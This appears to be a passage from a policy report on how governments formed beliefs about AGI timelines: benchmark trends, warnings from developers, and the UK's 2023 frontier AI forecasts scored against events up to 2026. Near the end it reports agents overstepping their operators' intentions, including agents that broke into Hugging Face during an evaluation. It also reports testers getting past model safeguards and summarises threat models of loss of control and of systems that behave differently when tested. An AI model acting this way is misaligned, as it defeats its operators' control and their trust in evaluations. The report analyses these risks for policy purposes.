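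*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR's time horizon with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred METR's figures from models' general capability scores. But if the horizon for real work were 33 times shorter and also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months. It would take much longer if Naam is right that the gap is widening.

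### Where the evidence stood in late 2026

One test of real work showed rapid progress. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent then met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

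In 2025, experts disagreed sharply about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems selected in 2000, by 2040. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 81% or more. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer can check every step of such a proof, so the result is little evidence of how well AI does work whose quality a computer cannot check.

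Models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's November tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction depends on similar judgement, so this weakness bears directly on whether AI can take over AI research.

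Models were also less dependable than their headline scores suggest. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors. Negele and colleagues had reported a similar weakness in 2025, finding that models struggled to recognise a fourth stripe added to an Adidas logo. Even small error rates matter in long jobs. If mistakes were independent, a system that was right 97% of the time at each step would complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time. These models were not AGI by the standard of matching people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

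### The forecasts of November 2026

The most dramatic change in forecasts that autumn came from evidence about AI's role in AI research. If AI speeds up the research that improves it, extending past trends will give dates that are too late. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

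METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This is the point, as they define it, at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would meet most definitions of AGI. Even a 35% chance would fall in the highest likelihood band of Britain's risk register.

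Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence behind this forecast. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The forecast also warrants caution because, less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues kept that model and selected the runs that matched METR's estimate, which produced a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This date therefore relies on a part of the model that the group had thought very unlikely. Their simpler extrapolations, which leave out further acceleration from AI, mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

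The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo, the lead author of its *AI 2027* scenario, pushed his central estimate for AGI back from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. He moved it forward again in 2026. A ministry that planned around each new date would have changed its plans several times in a year, but it could have kept the same contingency plan throughout by treating AGI by 2030 as a serious possibility.

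The results of November 2026 came too late to explain what governments had already done. When Congress created its AGI committee in December 2025, the leading model's time horizon was about five hours, and the best score recently recorded on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%.

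## How did developers and researchers change officials' beliefs?

Most officials learned about progress in AI from people who built or studied it. Those people signed open letters, met heads of government, took jobs in ministries and sent in forecasts. It is harder to show that any of this changed officials' beliefs.

### How to infer influence

Timing alone is weak evidence of what changed an official's mind. Warnings and products arrived together in early 2023, so an official who became worried a month after an open letter may have been influenced by the letter or by trying ChatGPT. Shared wording is better evidence, because a minister who repeats a sentence from a warning has at least seen it. But speechwriters also borrow sentences and add citations to defend decisions that ministers have already made. Officials' own accounts are useful when they explain why someone changed course, though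 people tend to prefer explanations that reflect well on them. Internal documents from the time are the best evidence, but governments seldom release them.

Another check is to look for officials who heard the same message and did not change.

### The warnings of spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 was released. The signatories asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

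No leading laboratory paused, but some of the letter's other requests had more success. The signatories wanted governments to track highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters. The order closely resembled the request, but researchers had proposed such tracking before the letter, so the officials who drafted the order could have found the idea elsewhere.

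On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His warning was unusual that spring because it was about timing. The pause letter gives no date for AGI. The one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, released on 30 May doesn't either, so an official could agree with it and still think AGI was 50 years away. Its signatories, who included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

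Among developers' and researchers' warnings, the extinction statement is the easiest to trace in official texts. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in full to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* that September, and added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated. Three days earlier, in her *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, she had called it "telling" that the makers of AI were asking politicians to regulate it.

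Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, also quoted the statement and came close to saying that it caused his policy. In his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), on 26 October, he said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act". He also called the most extreme outcomes unlikely, said some experts thought they would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over them. Sunak was acting on a possibility he did not expect to happen, which makes it a planning assumption in the sense used earlier.

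Sunak's tone had changed since the spring. Hayward (2023) recalled in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* that a government white paper in March had called for light-touch regulation. As scientists issued warnings and the public panicked about ChatGPT, the government began to brief journalists that it would take a harder line. But in October Sunak still refused to "rush to regulate". The warnings seem to have affected how he described the danger, and perhaps what he spent money on, more than his view of regulation.

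Oliver Dowden, the UK's deputy prime minister, accepted the developers' account of where they were heading but rejected the pause that other experts wanted. In a speech published by the United Nations, he said that despite experts' "entreaties" he did not believe governments could "hold back the tide". He then told delegates that the companies' stated aim was to build superintelligence.

### Two meetings in May 2023

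On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of four companies. Tom's Hardware lists them as OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google's Sundar Pichai. President Biden dropped by, according to the White House readout (2023). The White House listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values.

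Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, eight days after Altman testified to the US Senate. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

The two governments had heard from much the same companies within three weeks, but only the British list included existential threats. Sunak may have been more receptive than Biden's officials. The White House also wrote its own readout, while the British text was a joint statement with the companies. In either case, a meeting with company heads was not enough to get existential threats into an official text.

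Sunak's meeting took place six days before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have been the source of the phrase, although the pause letter or Hinton's departure could have been. The meeting also cannot explain why Britain gave £100 million to its Foundation Model Taskforce, a new unit for work on advanced AI, because ministers had announced the money in April.

### Researchers inside government

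Some British officials had been hearing from AI researchers privately for longer. A former Downing Street adviser who worked under Boris Johnson's aide Dominic Cummings wrote in The Spectator (2023) that researchers at technology companies had told his team they were much closer to superintelligent AI than the public discussion suggested. He wrote that some were frightened by systems they could not understand or predict, and that his team "grew increasingly concerned".

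The adviser's account is first-hand testimony that private conversations changed beliefs. The adviser also said these dangers were the reason for the AI summit that Sunak was about to host at Bletchley Park. That claim is weaker, because it concerns a later prime minister's decision and the adviser published it days before the event. The conversations may also have inspired the sentence about non-aligned AGI in Britain's 2021 strategy, but we would need the strategy's drafts to confirm this.

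By the autumn of 2023, people who had publicly warned about AI were working for the British government. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had called for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* that April, and in June the government made him chair of the taskforce. *Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall* announced that the taskforce had recruited Bengio. It had also formed partnerships with ARC Evals, which later became METR, and with the Center for AI Safety, which had issued the extinction statement. The taskforce also recruited from outside this circle. *Secretary of State speech to AI Fringe* names Rumman Chowdhury as the person chosen to lead its work on AI's effects on society.

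Appointments are ambiguous evidence that advisers changed officials' beliefs, since ministers choose advisers whose views they already find persuasive. The same problem arises in the United States, where the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which ARC Evals grew, and publicly put a substantial probability on an AI takeover. His appointment shows that the department was willing to listen to someone with those views, but not who had persuaded it to do so.

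Fellowships also gave AI specialists access to officials. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was placing AI fellows in federal departments and congressional committees. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on catastrophic risks from AI, paid their salaries. A fellow may be the only person in an office who knows the subject, and can draft memos, questions for witnesses and parts of bills. *Politico*'s reporting on who paid the fellows and where they worked suggests that they had influence, but showing it would require a text that a fellow had altered, or an official who credited a fellow with changing their mind.

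Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, thought that Washington had heard too little from AI researchers. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he told an audience of researchers that many of them had once considered it dangerous to raise AGI in Washington, because doing so might speed up the risks they feared. As a result, he argued, many officials were unaware of the possibility that AGI could arrive soon, or discounted it. This is one man's recollection, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a coordinated campaign had persuaded Washington by 2023.

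### Essays and dated forecasts

The most influential warnings of 2023 gave officials a danger without a date. Developers and former developers soon supplied dates.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He estimated that training compute was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms added roughly another threefold. Together these made "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner compared the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student, and expected another step of that size by 2027. The weak point of this argument, as with the scaling laws, is the inference from more compute to greater ability. He also predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US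 government would start its own AGI project, which he compared to the Manhattan Project.

Ivanka Trump recommended Aschenbrenner's essay on social media that September. Her post shows that the essay had reached the future president's family, but not that it affected his policy. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison, which suggests that some commissioners or their staff had read him, but people often compare large government technology programmes to the Manhattan Project.

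Companies also sent forecasts directly to governments. When the White House invited comments on its AI plan in March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. It cited this forecast in support of requests that included government testing of models for security risks, tighter export controls on chips and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

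A public submission proves what a company told officials, but not that the officials believed it. The White House's July 2025 plan also called for government evaluation of advanced models, but it gave no date for AGI. Officials may have wanted the testing for ordinary security reasons.

Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper on AGI safety in April 2025. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* reported the company's view that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and noted that governments' interest in AI risk had fallen significantly. At a summit in Paris two months earlier, Vice President JD Vance had said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Developers were giving officials more specific dates just as officials were becoming less receptive to the warnings that came with them. Officials may still have believed the dates, since a politician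 who thinks AGI is near, and that a rival state might build it first, has a reason to hurry.

### Public warnings from laboratory staff in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) summarised his complaint as a failure to grasp the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Coxon said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post passed 150 million views (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

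Colleagues backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, had wondered publicly for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

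Officials' first reactions varied widely. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop". President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. He worried that the United States might lose its lead over China, which he estimated at about a year. The European Commission called for global rules the same week, and members of Congress proposed limits. Democratic governors hurried to show that they took the warnings seriously, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026).

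These reactions mostly matched what each side had already been saying, so they are weak evidence that the warnings changed anyone's mind. They do show that public alarm can fail to persuade officials. Few warnings about AI had reached so many people, yet in those first weeks the president called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" that helped China.

### Did companies capture the debate?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the officials who are supposed to oversee it. AI companies have a motive to do this, because investors will pay more for a company that might build AGI. In September 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said the leading companies were building a "moat". By presenting themselves as the safest investment, they could make it harder for smaller rivals to grow.

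Others object that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this point in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), noting that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. Experts had made a similar complaint about Sunak's speech three years earlier, in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*.

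The online essay *AGI Hype* argues that AI companies lose nothing by encouraging officials to focus on AGI, whether or not it is coming. If AGI arrives, the essay reasons, nobody can predict how today's policies will affect the companies' profits. If it does not arrive, and officials have spent the intervening years on AGI, the companies can sell ordinary AI under loose rules on copyright, transparency and market power.

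The argument depends on the assumption that work on AGI displaces work on existing systems. This can happen in a small ministry, but the EU's AI Act covers both the most capable general-purpose models and everyday uses such as software that screens job applicants. The essay also concedes that incentives cannot reveal anyone's intentions. One reader replied that if AGI is imminent, it remains so even though some people profit from predicting it.

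Disclosed documents provide better evidence of self-interest. In June 2023, while OpenAI's chief executive was publicly calling for regulation, *Time* published papers it had obtained from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules. They showed that in 2022 OpenAI had privately opposed a rule that would have treated its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk.

The people giving the warnings did not all share these interests. Most of the pause letter's prominent signatories were academics. Hinton gave up his job at Google before he spoke out, and Coxon said he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. Other cases are less clear. Elon Musk signed the pause letter in the same month he incorporated xAI, a rival AI company that would have gained time to catch up if the leaders had stopped. Researchers who study catastrophic risk also depend on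 grants from people who take it seriously.

A company that asks for limits on its own industry may be sincere, or may expect the rules to hurt its competitors more. The limits it asks for can help indicate which. A pause on training anything above GPT-4 would have set OpenAI back more than any other company. Every company would have to pay for licences and audits, but a large one can afford them more easily.

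An official can discount a self-interested warning without ignoring it, using the odds form of Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if AGI is near ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose an official starts with a 20% probability that AGI is near. If a chief executive would warn of imminent AGI 90% of the time when it is near and 80% of the time when it is not, the warning raises that probability only to 22%. If a researcher is three times as likely to resign in alarm when AGI is near, a resignation raises it from 20% to 43%. These numbers are invented, and the factor of three is probably too high. The leading laboratories employ so many people that someone was likely to resign in alarm whether or not AGI was near, and a sincere person can still be wrong.

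Capture is therefore a better explanation of which policies officials heard about than of why they came to think AGI possible. The surveys of 2022 and 2023 show that the views of researchers outside the companies were moving in the same direction. Officials also had few people outside the industry to ask. Beall complained in 2025 that they had only the assessments of "the very people who are building these systems" on the range of possible futures. This explains why governments relied on the industry, but the advice they received was still biased.

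### Once governments could test models

In his October 2023 speech, Sunak said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and said that companies had already given Britain privileged access to theirs. The United States created its own institute soon afterwards.

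In late 2024 the two institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, cyber-attacks and software development, and found that testers could routinely get around its safeguards with publicly known methods, a result that a company has little reason to publicize. By December 2025 the British institute had enough results to publish its own trends, so British officials no longer had to rely on companies' claims that their models were improving quickly. The institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete without help was doubling about every eight months, similar to the rate that METR had found for software tasks.

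The tests were a limited check on the industry. Companies gave access voluntarily, and many of the testers had come from the same laboratories and research groups that had issued the warnings. Tests also measure what a model can do now. Their results can support or undermine the claim that progress is fast, but officials still have to make a difficult extrapolation to estimate a date for AGI.

Sunak also proposed an international panel, modelled on the one that reviews climate science, to report on the state of AI. The proposal led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. It gave officials a common summary that did not come from a company, and described experts' disagreement about how soon AGI might arrive without settling on a date. Its effect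 on leaders is hard to detect. Vance gave his speech in Paris less than two weeks after the report came out, and Bengio complained that the summit had missed an opportunity to take the risks seriously.

The United States government continued testing AI models after the change of administration, through a body renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center was already evaluating some of the leading companies' models when Trump dismissed the warnings of September 2026.

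## What did the UK's 2023 frontier AI papers forecast, and how have they fared?

The British government published forecasts about AI models before it had an institute to test them. On 25 October 2023, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park, it released three papers on the capabilities and dangers of advanced AI. Few other official forecasts in this field are both specific enough and old enough to check.

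### Who wrote the papers, and from what

UK officials wrote the discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) to make the case for more research into AI risk, drawing mainly on published studies. Eight outside reviewers commented on the text, including Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype. The officials acknowledged that they had concentrated on evidence for the risks, so the paper is a better guide to what could go wrong than to how likely it is.

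The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the UK Government's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* after consulting experts between April and September 2023. It thanked more than 50 of them, including Geoffrey Hinton and the Google DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, but also Michael Wooldridge, whose evidence had helped persuade the House of Lords committee in 2018 that there had been almost no progress towards AGI.

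The shortest paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, has ten numbered paragraphs and no named authors. Sunak called it an assessment by the intelligence community, but it lists intelligence assessments as just one of its sources, alongside research, expert opinion and public information. It does not cover military uses.

The security assessment and *Future Risks* both print the "probability yardstick" that British intelligence analysts use. It defines "unlikely" as 25–35%, "highly unlikely" as 10–20% and "highly likely" as 80–90%, so a reader can convert many of the two papers' statements into probabilities and score them. The discussion paper has no such scale and relies mostly on "could" and "may".

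### AGI, loss of control and extinction

*Future Risks*, a UK Government paper, defined AGI as human-level or better performance across "most cognitive tasks". The experts consulted for it expected an early form of AGI anywhere from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive. Several people at leading laboratories thought some form of it possible within five to ten years (2028 to 2033). The paper said this was not a representative sample. It also warned that many of those predicting imminent AGI had a commercial interest in it, and that companies' incentives were "highly likely" to influence what they said in public and in private.

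The range accurately reflected disagreement but was too wide to help a minister choose a planning date. The UK government's discussion paper was more useful. It reported that in some surveys the median researcher saw a greater than 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, and that some forecasts based on computing trends agreed. It added that many researchers, "if not most", did not expect AI to match humans' general abilities within 20 years. Both statements can be true, since someone who put the chance at 15% by 2035 and 40% by 2043 would agree with each. The paper thus gave ministers a probability for an early date, which the White House's 2016 report had not done.

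The discussion paper also described two ways people might lose control of AI. In one, they gradually hand over decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective, until taking them back becomes too difficult. In the other, AI systems act to increase their own influence. To do this, a system would have to be disposed to reduce human control and able to overcome countermeasures. That disposition could come from a malicious user or from goals that developers did not intend. Officials saw early signs of relevant abilities, such as deception in simple games, but judged them too weak to pose a significant risk.

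The Government Office for Science concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems, by which it meant human extinction or societal collapse. This is a weak claim, because the same is true of many remote dangers. In its summary, the office added that many experts considered such a threat "highly unlikely", which would mean 10–20% on the paper's own yardstick. That is alarmingly high for extinction and probably not what the office meant, since it was describing outside experts' opinions and used "very low likelihood" instead in the body of the paper.

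### Sunak's speech and the Bletchley Declaration

Sunak presented the papers in his speech on 26 October and called it "highly unusual" for a government to publish such analysis. He began with weapons, terrorism and crime, then turned to the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI through "super intelligence", in "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He fairly summarised the papers' view of the risk, but left out what they said about timing, gave no date of his own and did not mention AGI by name. He treated the uncertainty as a reason to test models before legislating, asking how ministers could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

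Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer and one of the experts whom the Government Office for Science had thanked, said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation is very inexact and often no better than random. This is a good objection to the dates for AGI, but a weaker one to forecasts that looked only 18 months ahead.

On 1 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic" harm from the most capable models, and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They did not mention AGI or say when such harm might occur. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noted in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* that the text did not go as far as warning of AI takeover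 or extinction. The declaration was milder than Sunak's speech, which had quoted the warning about extinction in full. It is good evidence that rival governments could accept loss of control as a subject for diplomacy, but it does not show whether they thought AGI was near.

### Twelve forecasts compared with events

Much of the evidence on outcomes comes from *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science's update of its earlier work. The office is therefore providing evidence about its own forecasts, although most of the figures come from METR, Anthropic and other outside bodies. *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Narayan (2026), describes recent incidents involving AI agents. Professional Security's *AI safety report* describes fraud and hacking, and Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights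 Emerging Risks* covers the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Forecast | Paper | Outcome by late 2026 | Source for the outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of development is "unlikely" to slow by 2025 | Security assessment | Models went from four-minute software tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks in February 2026 | Government Office for Science | Borne out |
| Generative AI is "unlikely" to fully automate hacking by 2025 | Security assessment | AI did 80–90% of the work in one espionage campaign in 2025 | Government Office for Science | Borne out |
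| Criminals are "highly likely" to use AI for more frequent and sophisticated fraud | Security assessment | Thieves stole $25 million with a live deepfake; North Korean operatives used AI to expand job fraud | Professional Security; Government Office for Science | Borne out |
| Open models are "highly unlikely" to surpass the best commercial ones by 2025 | Security assessment | Open models trailed by about three months | Government Office for Science | Borne out |
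| Political and social risks will become as significant as digital ones by 2025 | Security assessment | Manipulation with AI was documented but not widespread | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not borne out |
| Criminals are "less likely" to create novel malware with AI by 2025 | Security assessment | State-backed hackers wrote malicious code with AI, but its novelty is unclear | Professional Security | Untestable |
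| Synthetic media "could" be a large proportion of online content by 2026 | Security assessment | Concern about deepfakes grew; the forecast set no threshold | Security Management | Untestable |
| Near-future AI could lower some barriers to biological and chemical weapons | Discussion paper | Developers added safeguards because tests could not rule out help to novices | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Partly |
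| Future AI might pursue unintended goals in ways that reduce human control | Discussion paper | Agents took consequential actions that their operators did not intend | Narayan | Partly |
| IT, finance and law are the sectors most exposed to disruption of jobs | Discussion paper | Hiring slowed more in exposed jobs, but the cause is unproven | Government Office for Science | Partly |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta will lead, perhaps joined by Amazon and Apple | *Future Risks* | The first three still lead, joined by xAI and Chinese developers | Government Office for Science | Partly |
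| Human-level AI has a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2035, on some surveys | Discussion paper | The date has not arrived | None possible yet | Untestable |

The four forecasts that came true all have a term from the yardstick, so they can be given a Brier score. This is the average squared gap between each probability and the result, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Taking the middle of each range, the security assessment gave 30% to a slowdown, 30% to fully automated hacking, 15% to open models taking the lead and 85% to worse fraud:

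(0.30² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.15²) / 4 ≈ 0.06

All four forecasts came true, but four is a very small sample, and other readers might have picked different statements to test. If the stated probabilities were exactly right and the events independent, all four would come true only about 35% of the time (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.85), so luck may account for part of the result.

In the forecast that clearly failed, analysts wrote without any yardstick term that risks to political systems would become as significant as digital risks by 2025. "Significant" is vague, and someone who gives more weight to lost public trust could judge the forecast less harshly. But fraud and hacking had caused large, traceable losses by then, while evidence of widespread AI manipulation was still missing.

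The UK government's security assessment covered about 18 months, to the spring of 2025, and its forecast about hacking was correct for that period but soon out of date. Later that year Anthropic reported the Chinese espionage campaign, in which people still made the key decisions. Narayan told Parliament in September 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute had put the doubling time at about eight months. A department that still relied on the 2023 forecast would have badly underestimated what attackers could automate.

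The discussion paper said only that advances in AI could reduce some barriers to biological weapons, and that significant obstacles to laboratory work remained. The Government Office for Science went further in its 2026 update, writing that AI systems had crossed critical thresholds in 2025 and now "substantially increase the risk of severe misuse". It cited an announcement by Anthropic, but Anthropic had tightened its safeguards as a precaution and had not concluded that its model crossed the threshold. Developers' behaviour since the paper suggests that they take the danger seriously, but it does not establish how much a model would help someone in a real laboratory.

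On loss of control, there is more evidence of disposition than of capability. Narayan described agents given a task and left to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all reported agents that took consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. In July, for instance, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described the following month. None of this was the permanent and catastrophic loss of control that some experts feared in 2023 and that officials then called "hypothetical". But disposition, one of the two requirements for it, was no longer hypothetical.

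The discussion paper identified sectors where jobs were exposed to AI but did not predict how many people would lose work. The Government Office for Science reports that hiring has slowed more sharply for entry-level and exposed jobs, but there is little robust evidence that AI is the cause. Only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and within those firms fewer than a third of employees did. Exposure may have been the right thing to measure, but employers have adopted AI too unevenly to test the forecast fully.

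### Which of the five scenarios came closest?

The Government Office for Science considered numerical forecasting a limited tool for AI, so it also wrote five scenarios for 2030. It chose five uncertain factors and imagined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

The Government Office for Science said the scenarios were not predictions and gave none of them a probability. It assumed no new intervention by the British government and left out any largely benign future to give policymakers problems to solve. The full version, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), scores each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on the five factors.

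| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI: open-source agents cause accidents and attacks | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce: narrow systems automate jobs and provoke a backlash | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West": many moderately capable systems, with widespread misuse | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
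| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge: a large company plausibly claims to have AGI | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints: progress slows and investors move on | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

On the evidence above, late 2026 might score 4 for capability, 2 for access, 2 for safety, 4 for use and 2 for cooperation. These are rough judgements. Access is the hardest to score because a few companies control the best models but open ones follow within months. The differences between these scores and each scenario's add up to 5 for both the Wild West and the Knife's Edge, 6 for AI Disrupts the Workforce, 8 for Unpredictable Advanced AI and 9 for AI Disappoints.

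The story in the Knife's Edge scenario breaks the tie. In it, a large company has the most capable system and sells access to it, with rivals close behind. Evaluators are unsure whether the system behaves differently because it recognises a test, and some researchers fear that it could improve itself beyond anyone's control. The scenario's original safety score of 4 was odd for such a world, and the office cut it to 1 when it revised the scenarios in 2026. With that correction, the Knife's Edge is the closest match. The main difference is that no system is yet widely accepted as AGI, but in the scenario that happens only close to 2030. The Wild West scenario is still a good description of what is happening behind the frontier, where criminals use AI for fraud and Chinese companies release capable open models.

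The "AI Disappoints" scenario has matched events least. In 2023 a cautious official could have treated it as the sensible default, since earlier AI booms had ended in disappointment.

### What the papers missed

The office's biggest mistake about agents was about which developers' agents would cause trouble. In its scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers release autonomous agents in the late 2020s without much safety infrastructure, and the agents hijack computing resources to reach their goals. Agents had started to exceed their instructions by 2026, earlier than in the scenario, but they belonged to leading laboratories with large safety teams and to the government's own testing institute.

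China is almost absent from the forecasts about who would lead. In *Future Risks*, the UK Government named only American companies and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company, and expected the next entrants to be companies like Amazon and Apple. The Wild West scenario included advanced models from authoritarian states, but the market forecast did not. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many governments.

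The papers also contained little about reinforcement learning, which drove much of the later progress. They focused on larger models, better data, new architectures and software that lets a model use tools. This may be why officials worried that a shortage of high-quality text by 2026 could hold models back.

Scenarios also have a limitation that better forecasting would not fix. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that the office's 2026 scenarios explore possible worlds without working out what a government must be able to do in them. The 2023 scenarios have the same limitation.

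### From Kyle to Burnham

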